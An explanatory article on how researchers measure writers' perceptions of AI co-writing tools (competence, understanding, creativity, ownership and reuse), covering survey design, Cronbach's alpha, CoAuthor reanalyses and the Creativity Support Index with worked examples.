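# How Writers Perceive an AI Co-Writer: Survey Measures of Competence, Understanding, Creativity, Ownership and Reuse

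## What does it mean to measure a writer's view of an AI co-writer?

In AI co-writing, a person and a language model (software that generates text in reply to text) both contribute words, ideas or revisions to a text. Researchers who study it usually give the writer a short questionnaire at the end to measure how competent the writer found the system, how well it seemed to understand what they wanted, how creative it seemed, how much the text feels like their own, and whether they would use the system again.

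Take a tenant who is writing to her landlord about a broken boiler. She types an opening, and the model offers a next sentence, which she keeps. She ignores the one after that, asks for a firmer ending and rewrites part of what comes back. When the letter is done, at 300 words, she rates five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- The AI was capable.
- The AI understood what I was trying to say.
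- The letter makes its case in an original way.
- The letter feels like mine.
- I would use the AI again.

The statements appear on the same screen and use the same scale, but they are about four different things. "Capable" is a judgement of the system, which includes more than the model. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, point out that people deal with a model, an interface and the hidden logic that builds the prompts all at once, so an awkward accept button can lower a rating that appears to be about the model alone. The statement about understanding also names the system, but the tenant judges it from the interaction, by how often she had to rephrase and how much she threw away. Originality is a property of the finished text, and a stranger could rate it as well as she could. The last two statements concern the writer herself, one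 describing her tie to the letter and the other predicting her own behaviour.

A writer can judge the interaction and the text differently. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a writer's perception of control over the process, and ownership as personal investment in the final text and attribution of it to oneself. The tenant may have decided every step and still feel little ownership of the letter because it sounds like a solicitor's.

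### The forms of co-writing

By 2026 people write with models in at least four ways, and many documents pass through several of them.

Inline suggestions appear at the cursor. In the editor built for *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), the writer presses a button and one sentence of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) appears in light grey. The sentence turns black if the writer accepts it. Inline tools work on a sentence or a paragraph and, as *TreeWriter* (2026) notes, take little account of the document's overall structure.

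In chat drafting, the writer describes what they want and the model writes it, either in the chat or on a shared page beside it. *CoWriter* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) treats a chat window, a shared page and uploaded sources as the standard arrangement, and tests its own system against it.

Revision, which starts from existing text, is probably the most underrated of the four, given how much attention ghostwriting gets. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that writing dominated work-related use of the chatbot. Harvard's D3 institute, summarising the research, reported that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of those writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or summarise existing text. Word processors have since added revision tools. *Google Docs just gave Gemini four new AI tricks* (Mehrotra,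 2026) described a feature that uses Google's model to suggest edits automatically.

Finally, agents carry out a whole job over many steps. GadgetBond's *The Copilot app can now create and edit Office documents* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft's assistant can produce and edit entire Word files. Amar and colleagues built a more conversational agent that leads the writer through seven steps, from setting a goal to a final review, and asks for the writer's ideas along the way.

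Users of inline suggestions, chat assistants, editing tools and agents will interpret "the AI understood what I was trying to say" differently, so the same score can mean different things. Users of inline suggestions judge whether the next sentence fitted, while chat users judge whether the AI followed a brief, perhaps after two corrections. Users of an editing tool judge whether it changed the wording without changing the meaning, and users of an agent judge whether it inferred the purpose, the reader and what to leave out from a few lines of instruction.

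Ownership shifts in the same way. *PeerPen* (2026) studied people who used an AI tool to write supportive replies in online mental health communities. One participant called the work "about a 50-50 effort" and felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a reply first and then let the tool strengthen it. Two others felt they were cleaning up the tool's text, and one of them wished the order were reversed. *PeerPen* infers that who goes first matters more than how much each side contributes. A few interview remarks are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that writers can base a sense of ownership on who wrote first as well as on how much of the text they wrote.

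### From an impression to a score

Felt ownership is a construct, which is something a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly. An item is one survey question or statement. A Likert item is a statement that people rate on an ordered scale of agreement, usually with five or seven points. The points are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3 may be smaller than the step from 5 to 6.

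Averaging several items gives a composite score. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of people writing argumentative essays with suggestions from GPT-4.1, built its ownership score from three seven-point items. Writers rated the statement "I feel like I am the author of the text," a claim to be the main contributor to the content, and a claim to be "totally accountable" for it. The average can hide differences between writers. Someone who answers 6, 5 and 7 scores 6, and so does someone who answers 7, 7 and 4, who feels strongly like the author but less accountable for the result.

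Researchers have to decide which survey items to average into a score. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), on AI help with writing about gratitude, computed its ownership score only for people who had answered every item, and treated three slider questions as separate outcomes rather than including them in the score. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) measured control, satisfaction and ownership with one item each. Single items ask less of participants, but researchers can't check whether a second wording would have drawn the same answer.

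Many items are ad hoc, meaning that researchers wrote them for their own study and did not validate them separately. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of tools that support creative work. Of the 101 that measured general usability, 84 used ad hoc items, and only 20 used the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire.

Any of these scores should be reliable and valid. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives consistent results, and valid to the extent that evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the intended construct. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) sets out several kinds of support for validity. The weakest is face validity, which means only that the items look right. Convergent validity is stronger, and requires different measures of the same construct to correlate. A measure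 that is valid for one group may not be valid for another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of an intelligence test that is well validated on people but given to a dog. We learn little about the dog from its score of zero. Similarly, items written for people who accept or reject single sentences may not be valid for people who request whole drafts.

### Cronbach's alpha

The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which expresses how closely the items in a composite go together. In its standardised form

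α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation with one another. For three items with r = 0.77, the numerator is 3 × 0.77 = 2.31, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.77 = 2.54, and alpha is about 0.91. That is close to the ownership score in *AI Personalization Paradox*, whose reported alpha is 0.907. (Published alphas usually come from a version based on the items' variances, which gives the same result when all the items vary equally.)

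Alpha also rises with the sheer number of items. Ten items that correlate at a feeble 0.3 still reach 0.81.

A high alpha shows that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too, but not that the items are about the same thing. In the same study, the satisfaction score averages how much people enjoyed the task, how satisfied they were with the outcome, and how satisfied they were with the AI's help. These are judgements of an activity, a text and a system, yet alpha is 0.913, slightly higher than for ownership. Perhaps a good session raises all three ratings together. But if the score falls, readers can't tell from the average alone whether people were disappointed with the essay or the software.

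Shared wording can have the same effect. *What are we really measuring?* argues that items may cluster statistically because they use similar vocabulary, regardless of their psychological content. For example, a scale made of three paraphrases of one sentence would have a high alpha.

A lower alpha can be appropriate when the items cover different kinds of contribution. Writers in *AI Personalization Paradox* also rated how much the AI had contributed to the ideas, the organisation, the wording and the whole. Alpha for these four items was 0.755, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. A model can polish every phrase without supplying any ideas, so a good set of items about credit should allow those ratings to differ.

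### Correlations and study designs

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. Items that correlate at 0.77 share about 59% of their variance, while items that correlate at 0.3 share only 9%.

CoAuthor, a 2022 study of people writing with GPT-3, illustrates a typical use of such ratings. Reza and colleagues cite it for a correlation between felt ownership and the proportion of the text that people wrote themselves. Such a correlation doesn't show whether the ratings are too high or too low. If every writer overstated their own share by exactly 20 percentage points, claimed and actual shares would still correlate perfectly. The correlation also doesn't show what causes felt ownership, because people who cared little about an essay from the start may both keep more of the model's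 text and feel less attached to the result.

In a between-person design, each participant uses one version of a system, and researchers compare groups. *AI Personalization Paradox* compared writers who got suggestions based on passages they had highlighted with writers who got suggestions based on all the reading material. Because each participant sees only one version, their ratings can't be influenced by comparison with another. But one person's 5 may be another person's 6, and a study needs many participants for these differences to even out.

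In a within-person design, every participant uses every version, so each person's ratings can be compared with their own. Amar and colleagues had 14 graduate students write one blog post with the agent and another with the ordinary chat arrangement. This design largely cancels out personal rating habits, but the first session can affect the second, so the researchers varied the order.

*Who Owns the Text?* combined the two designs with 176 participants. Everyone wrote a business email unaided, a proposal with generic suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" named Emma. For half the participants, the suggestions also imitated a sample of their own writing. The comparison between those halves is clean, but the comparison across tasks is less so because the genre changed along with the assistance, and people may well feel differently about a cover letter than about an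 email, whatever software they use.

### Writers, readers and logs

Evidence about a writing session can come from the writer, from someone who reads only the result, or from a record of what happened on screen.

First-person ratings come from the writer and are the only direct evidence of felt ownership, though mood, politeness and other factors can bias them. Third-party ratings come from people, or nowadays models, that took no part in the writing. In *Who Owns the Text?*, two trained raters and GPT-4o scored each text for sentence structure, vocabulary, coherence and argument. An outside reader can judge the boiler letter persuasive without knowing whose argument it was.

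Log measures are computed from recorded behaviour. Suppose the tenant accepted 120 words from the model and later changed 40 of them. By the definitions in *AI Personalization Paradox*, her revision intensity is 40/120, or 0.33, and her AI reliance is the 80 unchanged words divided by the letter's 300, or 0.27. These figures do not depend on her memory, but they miss any argument that she took from the model and typed out in her own words.

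Usage logs also need interpretation. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested interfaces that deliberately slow users down, including one that required longer input before it would return much output. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's earlier output. A researcher who measured effort by the number of words typed would have counted both as effort.

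According to *Authorship Drift* (2026), research on authorship has relied mostly on surveys, and few studies have examined perceptions and behaviour together. Amar and colleagues collected writers' opinions, interaction logs and outside ratings. Eleven of their 14 writers found the agent more engaging than the ordinary arrangement, and two found it less so. In the logs, the agent made 0.57 bids for the writer's involvement per 100 words, compared with 0.24 in the ordinary arrangement. Outside raters mostly preferred the posts written with the agent for fluency and interest. The three kinds of evidence agree, but the log figure is less reliable than it may appear because a language model decided what counted as a bid. Across the labelling tasks, the model's agreement with human annotators averaged 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

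### Jingle and jangle

Researchers throughout this field make two labelling errors that psychologists call the jingle fallacy (using one label for different constructs) and the jangle fallacy (using different labels for the same construct). Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate the jangle fallacy with the statement "I finish whatever I begin", which can measure grit or conscientiousness depending on the questionnaire. Evaluations of language systems have the same problem. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) found that many studies never define what they set out to measure.

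"Ownership" is the obvious example in co-writing of one word used for different things. *Who Owns the Text?* averages four items on personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. *Who Thinks First?* measures agreement with "I would feel comfortable publishing this essay under my name", and Amar and colleagues likewise used willingness to publish under one's own name as their overall measure. These measures can differ, since a politician may happily publish a speechwriter's work without feeling any emotional connection to it. People can also interpret a single, plainly worded item in different ways. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 24 participants rated their "strong sense of personal ownership". When interviewers asked what ownership meant, 17 mentioned the human share of the work, 14 the origin of the ideas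 and 12 the wording and style, with many people giving more than one definition.

*AI Personalization Paradox* also contains an example of a jangle, in which measures with different names overlap in what they measure. Its "alignment" and "AI performance" scores both include an item, in nearly the same words, on whether the AI's outputs matched the writer's expectations. Any correlation between the two scores is therefore partly built in and does not by itself show that well-aligned systems perform better.

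Of the two errors, redundant scales are easier to catch. As *Beyond redundancy* observes, standard statistical tools can detect them, and psychologists have paid less attention to shared names that conceal real differences. Scales that duplicate each other will correlate highly in a single dataset. But if two studies use "ownership" to mean different things, the difference won't show up in the data unless someone gives both sets of items to the same writers.

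## What did the CoAuthor survey ask, and what did it find?

In an early project, *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) logged every keystroke of 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. After each session, the writers answered a survey that covered competence, understanding, creativity, ownership and reuse. Stanford's *What is CoAuthor?* offers the logs and survey answers for download, and several teams have reanalysed them.

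GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the ratings don't apply to the assistants people use now. The survey is still worth examining because it covers all five constructs with one question each and because later papers keep repeating its result on ownership. It also led to further work on evaluation. *Designing and evaluating language models for human interaction* (Lee, 2023) presents CoAuthor alongside HALIE, an evaluation framework for tasks beyond writing.

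### The writers and the system

Lee and colleagues recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Applicants had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%. The researchers graded trial texts from 201 people and admitted 100, of whom 63 took part in the main study. All but one were native English speakers.

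Each session began with one of 20 prompts. Ten were story openings from a Reddit forum, including one about a little pig who builds a house out of depleted uranium, and ten were questions from *The New York Times*, such as whether college athletes should get paid. Writers could answer the same prompt up to five times or skip it. They had to write for at least ten minutes, reach a clear ending or conclusion, and use the AI. Writers earned $2.50 per session.

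When a writer pressed the tab key, up to five possible next sentences appeared below the cursor. The writer could choose one to add to the end of the text, or keep typing to dismiss them all. Writers could guide the model only by writing more of the text.

The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was 0.3 or 0.75 for stories and 0.2 or 0.9 for essays. For stories, the more random setting also penalised repeated words, so two things changed at once. There was no condition without AI.

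### The questions

The survey asked whether English was the writer's first language, then about three possible benefits of the collaboration. Writers rated whether the suggestions were grammatical and made the text more fluent, whether the suggestions helped with new ideas, and whether they would have written something better alone. Lee and colleagues took these benefits from research on people writing together, which credits collaboration with greater fluency, pooled ideas and higher quality. The studies they cite are of second-language learners, a rather different population from the CoAuthor writers.

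The fluency statement covers two things at once, since a sentence can be grammatical and still interrupt a story. The statement about writing better alone is clearer, but the answers can't be checked because the writers never wrote unaided. Cheng, Lyons and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence-centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI* that the dataset also has no quality scores.

The next three questions were whether the system was competent in writing, whether it could write creative stories or persuasive essays, and whether it understood what the writer was trying to write. Lee and colleagues introduce all three under competence, which they define as having expert knowledge and the ability to perform a task successfully. They take this definition from a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, and cite no separate source for the creativity or understanding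 question.

Writers then said which aspects of the suggestions needed improvement and gave examples. One complained that GPT-3 had spelled "imminent" with an e. (The writer used the sentence anyway and corrected it.)

The last group covers the overall experience: how easy the writing was, how satisfied the writer was with the text, and how confident they felt about writing with the system's help. It also contains the two statements about ownership and reuse:

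- "I feel like the story/essay is mine."
- "If the system is available for free, I would reuse the system."

Lee and colleagues describe this group as common questions from papers on natural language processing, but don't name the papers. *IGA* (2021), a paper on an earlier writing assistant, illustrates this kind of question. Its participants rated how satisfied they were with the output, whether they would use the system again and how easy it was to learn.

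These are all ad hoc single items, so researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha for any of them, and writers had to decide for themselves what "mine" meant in the ownership item. The reuse item specifies a free system, and respondents had just been paid to use it, so it probably measures whether they found the tool pleasant more than whether they would seek it out.

### What the logs recorded

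The average text was 418 words long, and writers had typed 72.6% of it. They asked for suggestions 11.8 times per session and accepted one in 72.3% of these requests. Each request could bring up to five sentences, and the writer could take only one, so writers probably turned down most of the sentences they saw.

Writers changed little of the GPT-3 text they accepted. Shibani, Rajalakshmi and colleagues, in *Visual representation of co-authorship with GPT-3*, calculated that writers accepted a suggestion unchanged on 58% of requests, rejected all the suggestions on 29%, and accepted one and edited it on the remaining 13% or so. Their method counts only edits made immediately after accepting a suggestion, so it misses later revision. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, traced every character to the end of the session and found that 92.8% of GPT-3's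 characters remained. Writers deleted a slightly larger share of their own text (9.6%) than of the model's (7.2%).

The writers behind these averages used GPT-3 in very different ways. Shibani and colleagues describe one who asked for help twice, rejected the suggestions both times and wrote everything alone, and another who had GPT-3 write 22 of 36 sentences entirely.

### The correlation with ownership

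In both stories and essays, writers' feeling of ownership correlated at 0.3 with the share of the text they had typed. Their satisfaction with the text had little or no correlation with that share (0.1 for stories and 0.0 for essays).

With a correlation of 0.3, a linear relationship with the share of text the writer typed accounts for only 9% of the variance in ownership ratings. If a text is one standard deviation above average in typed share, the best guess for its ownership rating is only 0.3 standard deviations above average. Lee and colleagues round to one decimal place, so the correlation in their data could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, which is 6% to 12% of the variance.

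CoAuthor also examined editing, because research on people writing together had suggested that comments and edits affect ownership. The number of edits had a correlation of only 0.1 with ownership in both genres, and its correlation with satisfaction was 0.0 for stories and −0.1 for essays. I would not conclude much from this, because counting edits is a crude measure of editing.

 It counts runs of deletions and cursor movements, so a writer who moves the cursor around while rereading appears to be editing.

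Lee and colleagues present all of this as a source of hypotheses that would take experiments to test. Stanford HAI's *Meet CoAuthor, an Experiment in Human-AI Collaborative Writing* (2022) made a less cautious claim, reporting that using language models increased writers' productivity. The evidence is a correlation of 0.48 between the number of accepted suggestions and the amount of text that writer and model produced together. Every accepted suggestion adds a sentence to that total, so some correlation is inevitable, and the study had no unaided condition for comparison.

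Later papers have both overstated and understated the ownership result. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), apparently referring to CoAuthor, reports as a finding that people feel less ownership the less they write, but leaves out how weak the relationship is. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), apparently referring to the same work, calls it speculation and credits the first empirical evidence to later research by Joshi and Vogel. However, Lee and colleagues did have data showing a modest correlation, and they speculated about its cause.

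### How much weight can 0.3 bear?

The 63 writers took part in 1,445 sessions, an average of about 23 each. A writer who tends to give high ratings will do so repeatedly, so their 23rd answer adds less information than an answer from a new writer would.

Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in the writers' behaviour. They scored each session on a scale from relying on suggestions to revising one's own text. After they adjusted for genre, temperature and the share of text the writer typed, the variance between writers was 0.07 and the residual variance was 0.08. Differences between writers therefore accounted for nearly half of this variation (0.07/0.15, or 47%).

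A standard formula converts such a figure into an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ICC)

where n is the number of sessions, m is the number per writer, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that lies between writers. Cheng and colleagues analysed 1,435 sessions from 60 writers, so m is about 24, and the result is roughly 120. If ratings cluster as strongly as behaviour, an average rating from all those sessions is about as precise as one from 120 unrelated people. (They may cluster more or less strongly.)

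The correlation still holds after allowing for this, but it is much less precise. For 830 independent stories, a 95% confidence interval around 0.3 would run from about 0.24 to 0.36. If the 58 writers had written one story each, it would run from 0.05 to 0.52. The real uncertainty is probably between these two cases.

A larger problem is that the pooled correlation mixes differences between people with changes within a person. Suppose one writer always types 90% of her stories and rates ownership at 6, while another always types 60% and rates it at 4. The correlation across their pooled sessions is perfect, even though neither writer's share or rating ever changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that designers who want to increase ownership could keep the writer's share of the text high. That would work only if the same person feels more ownership when they type more, which the pooled correlation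 cannot establish.

This is a reasonable worry here because writers clearly differed in their habits, and they may also have differed in their feelings of ownership for unrelated reasons. Lee and colleagues scored how evenly writer and model took turns, from 0 (one side did everything) to 1 (an even split). One writer averaged about 0.45 and another less than 0.1, while the averages for different prompts were much closer together.

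Separating the two relationships requires knowing which writer wrote each text. Davalos and Zhang report that the release contains no writer identifiers, but Cheng and colleagues found participant IDs in the session metadata and used them, although they counted 60 writers rather than 63. They modelled behaviour, not the ownership rating. They use the word "ownership" for the logged share of text that the writer typed, which they split at the median of 76%. Their "higher ownership" writers typed more of the text but did not necessarily feel that it was more their own, so this is another case of the jingle fallacy, here within a single dataset.

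Recruitment also affects the results. In the task description, the researchers told people not to take part if they preferred to write alone or to let the AI write everything, and they disqualified anyone who ignored the system in the trial. Leaving out people who dislike AI help probably raises the ratings of competence and reuse. Excluding both extremes probably also lowers the correlation between typed share and ownership, because the typed share varies less. Even with this screening, Davalos and Zhang found 194 sessions with fewer than three AI insertions, including 56 with none.

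Random error in the single ownership item would also pull the correlation towards zero, and correcting for that requires a reliability estimate, which a single item can't provide. The correlation among writers in general could therefore be higher than 0.3, but it would still be very weak evidence of what would happen if a designer made one writer type more.

The writers were also experienced crowd workers, which matters because many of the reanalyses are about education. *Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays* (2024) acknowledges that the writers were not students, but argues that the tasks resemble those students do. *NIRVANA* (2026) provides logged, replayable sessions of students writing argumentative essays with generative AI.

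### Ratings of GPT-3's abilities

Lee and colleagues quote writers' comments about GPT-3 but give no average ratings of its competence, creativity or understanding. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) provide many of these averages in *Ink and Algorithm*, using the released survey data. They divided each session into one-minute windows, tracked how often the writer requested, accepted and modified suggestions, and sorted the sessions into four groups by their patterns over time. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

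| | Requests rose late | Steady, heavy use | Light use | Use concentrated early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | 10.1 | 18.3 | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| Characters from GPT-3 | 20% | 35% | 18% | 36% |
| Accepted suggestions modified | 46% | 17% | 36% | 34% |
| System was competent | 5.53 | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.89 |
| System understood me | 5.27 | 5.63 | 5.35 | 5.72 |
| System could write creatively | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.28 | 5.65 |
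| I would have done better alone | 3.01 | 3.56 | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| Satisfied with the text | 5.83 | 5.51 | 5.81 | 5.83 |

Every group rated GPT-3 well above the midpoint of 4 for competence, understanding and creativity. These ratings are high for a model that could not take an instruction in this editor, and they show how much such ratings depend on people's expectations and on who agrees to take part. Ratings for fluency were higher still, at 5.85 to 6.09, while those for help with new ideas were 5.21 to 5.57.

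GPT-3 supplied almost the same share of the text for steady users and early users, yet the early users rated its competence 0.45 points higher and were less inclined to think they would have done better alone. The amount of text people accept is evidently a poor indicator of their opinion of the system.

Yang and colleagues interpret the steady users' habit of leaving suggestions unedited as a sign of trust, and are surprised that this group was the most likely to think it could have done better without help. Haste would explain both findings, since someone earning a flat $2.50 per session can accept a mediocre sentence rather than take the time to fix it.

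The differences are small, however. The widest gap in competence, 0.50 points, is about a third of a standard deviation. Yang and colleagues also tested the groups as if every session came from a different person, so a few writers who completed many sessions and rated generously could explain some of the differences.

The creativity row is especially easy to misread. According to Lee and colleagues' appendix, writers judged whether the system could produce creative stories or persuasive essays, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues label the item "creative stories/essays" and average across both genres. If the appendix gives the correct wording, the row combines ratings of creativity with ratings of persuasiveness.

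It is also unclear whether writers rated ownership on a five-point or a seven-point scale. Lee and colleagues say five points in their results, while their appendix mentions seven points only for the three questions about benefits. Yang and colleagues describe the whole survey as running from 1 to 7, and they report averages above 5 for ease, satisfaction and confidence, which would be impossible on a five-point scale. Ownership belongs to the same group of questions, so it probably had seven points too. The correlation would be the same under either label, but an average would mean something different, because 4 is favourable on a five-point scale and neutral on a seven-point one. Neither team reports an average for ownership or for willingness to reuse.

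## How do questionnaires measure a system's perceived competence and creativity?

CoAuthor's definition of competence comes from a theory of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions you may be unable to monitor or control. That willingness depends partly on how people judge the other party's ability (having the skills that matter in a particular domain), benevolence (goodwill towards the person doing the trusting) and integrity (keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable).

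Ability is specific to a domain, so you can trust an accountant with your tax return but not with your wedding speech. Ability is also only one reason for trust. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind app that plans and drafts scripts. One writer compared using it to "collaborating with someone who is much more commercially minded". That remark is more about aims than skill, so a competence rating would miss it.

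Social psychologists use "competence" in a broader sense. In the warmth and competence model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues developed to explain stereotypes, people judge others by whether they mean well (warmth) and can carry out their intentions (competence). Warmth covers much of what Mayer and colleagues split into benevolence and integrity. Competence is a general impression that someone is capable and intelligent, and people tend to infer it from status. Respondents might therefore rate a famous language model as highly competent before using it.

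Both theories help sort out what writers say about software, though software is not their subject. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) presents a story-writing tool that prepares suggestions when the writer pauses. One participant found it "meddlesome" when it acted unprompted, yet appreciated that it was working in the background. A single competence score would have to combine both reactions.

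Some existing scales mix judgements of ability and integrity. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) used the Godspeed questionnaires, which roboticists devised for rating robots. The Godspeed scale for perceived intelligence includes the pairs incompetent–competent and ignorant–knowledgeable, but also irresponsible–responsible, which is closer to integrity than to ability.

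### Competent at what, and for whom?

A writer may think a model is capable in general but poor at the current task, and still find it useful. Researchers need separate questionnaire items to measure each of these judgments.

General items concern AI as a whole. Draxler and colleagues had participants rate the statement "AI is generally helpful" before they saw any text from the study, so these ratings could only reflect participants' existing beliefs.

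Items about specific writing tasks are more informative than a single competence rating, because a system can be good at one part of writing and bad at another. One writer told Mirowski and colleagues that Fabula was "not great at dialogue" but "really good at setting scenes". That writer would have to decide how much weight to give dialogue before rating Fabula's overall competence.

In *TreeWriter*, twelve university students edited long articles in an editor that arranges a document as a tree, and in Google Docs with Google's Gemini model, then rated each system from 1 to 7. The tree editor scored 6.33 for the helpfulness of its AI features and Google Docs scored 4.83. The gap was slightly wider for splitting sections into subsections (6.08 against 4.42), but only half a point for creating summaries (6.33 against 5.83). These separate ratings show that the advantage was greatest where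 the tree structure mattered most, which the general rating alone could not have shown. Because the tree editor ran on OpenAI's models, the ratings can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the model.

Helpfulness also depends on the writer's skill and needs, so a mediocre draft that wastes one writer's time can help another who is stuck. A playwright complained to Mirowski and colleagues that reviewing the generated versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. Other writers saw some use for the app in getting past "a bad first draft".

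A measure's label often obscures these differences. Yoshida and colleagues call one of their measures "Ability", but its only item, "Employing the AI in this tool significantly improved my writing efficiency", measures how much the system helped the writer. A fast, fluent writer could admire everything the system produced and still disagree with that item.

The label "Perceived AI competence" in Draxler and colleagues' second study is more misleading. Respondents rated their confidence in explaining what AI is, in having a conversation about it, and in their own knowledge of it. A high score means that respondents feel well informed about AI, whether or not they think the system writes well. The researchers use a more accurate name, "participants' AI competence", further down the same list of measures. Anyone who pooled studies by label would mistake this measure for a rating of GPT-3, which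 is another instance of the jingle fallacy.

Writers may also fail to notice a change in competence. In a second experiment, Yoshida and colleagues gave ten people two versions of their tool. One based its help only on the text so far, while the other also used the writer's behavior, such as typing speed and deletions. Participants opened 20.5% of the inline suggestions from the better-informed version and 7.4% from the other, but most noticed no difference. The gap was not statistically significant after correction for testing three outcomes (adjusted p = 0.094), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, these writers responded to better suggestions without being aware of it, and a competence rating would not have shown the improvement.

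### Three meanings of "creative"

The tenant in the opening example rated whether her letter made its case in an original way, which treats creativity as a property of the text. Researchers also use "creativity" to mean a property of the system, or something the system helps the writer do.

Two of Draxler and colleagues' items are about the system as a creator: "I think AI can be creative on its own" and "I believe AI can make something new by itself". The third item in the same block is about the product: "Products developed by AI can be considered as creative works". A respondent could accept that a poem is a creative work and still credit the creativity to the person who wrote the prompt. All three items are about AI in general, whereas CoAuthor's creativity question was about the system the writer had just used.

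Researchers can ask whether a system is creative without using the word "creative". In *CRAFT* (2026), a study of people writing fiction with AI on smart glasses, participants rated whether the system provided "unexpected yet useful/interesting perspectives for my writing". This wording follows the usual definition of creativity, which Cox and colleagues describe as both novelty and usefulness. But the item combines both qualities in one rating, so it is unclear how a writer who found the suggestions unexpected but useless should answer.

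In items about creativity support, writers rate their own creativity rather than the system's. A standard example is "I was able to be very creative while doing the activity". A writer can agree with this even if every suggestion was dull, as long as the suggestions prompted better ideas.

Researchers can ask readers to judge the creativity of the text. Mirowski and colleagues describe annotators who compared pairs of screenplays and chose the better one for plot, creativity, development, language and overall quality. The researchers also built an automatic rater, a language model that scores a story against 63 guidelines, mostly from writing manuals. One guideline is that the story should contain "a fresh and original twist". The rater's preferences correlated at 0.72 with the annotators' overall preferences, and at 0.83 after improvements.

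Those correlations are with overall quality, so they do not show that the rater detects creativity. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that a rater designed to reduce inconsistencies could filter out oddities that experienced writers value. Several of the experts they consulted wanted more unexpected output, and the idea of an "absurdity dial" came up.

Writers' comments on the same app differed widely depending on which kind of creativity they had in mind. Some called its output "generic" and "creative 101". Another found most of it inspiring, and attributed this to having supplied so much of their own material. One would use it only at the very beginning, for ideas to bounce off, and never again in production. The app could help that writer be creative even if its own output wasn't. A model could also produce an original story from a one-line request and leave the writer little to be creative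 about.

Respondents do not always distinguish these judgements from each other, or creativity from competence. The psychologist Dennis Hocevar warned that people who judge art have trouble distinguishing creativity from technical skill and aesthetic appeal. Fluent prose could likewise raise a writer's ratings of both competence and creativity. In CoAuthor, the group of sessions with the highest average rating for GPT-3's competence also had the highest for its creativity. GPT-3 may have been both more competent and more creative in those sessions, or writers may have based both ratings on one favourable impression.

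### The Creativity Support Index

The Creativity Support Index is a standard questionnaire for measuring how well a tool supports the writer's creativity. Cherry and Latulipe modelled it on a NASA workload survey (*Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, 2014). The index takes less than five minutes to complete and has six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, results worth effort, and collaboration.

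1. After using the tool, the writer rates twelve statements, two for each factor, from 0 (highly disagree) to 10 (highly agree). The two ratings add up to a factor score of at most 20.
2. The writer then compares the factors in pairs, each time choosing which matters more for the task. Six factors make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The number of times the writer chooses a factor, from 0 to 5, is its weight.
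3. The researcher multiplies each factor score by its weight, adds the six products and divides by three.

As a formula,

index = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c₆s₆) / 3

where s is a factor score and c is its weight. The weights always add up to 15, so the largest possible total is 15 × 20 = 300, and dividing by three puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose someone writes a short story alone with a chat assistant and answers as follows. The table paraphrases the statements.

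| Factor | The two statements | Ratings | Factor score | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Easy to explore many ideas; helpful for tracking them | 9, 8 | 17 | 5 | 85 |
| Expressiveness | Able to be very creative; able to be very expressive | 8, 8 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Results worth effort | Satisfied with the result; result worth the effort | 7, 7 | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Immersion | Attention on the activity, tool forgotten; absorbed enough to forget the tool | 4, 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
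| Enjoyment | Happy to use it regularly; enjoyed using it | 5, 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Collaboration | Others could work with me easily; easy to share ideas with others | Not applicable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 215 |

The index is 215 / 3 = 71.7. The assistant was not much fun and kept interrupting, but this writer cared most about exploring ideas, and the assistant was good at that.

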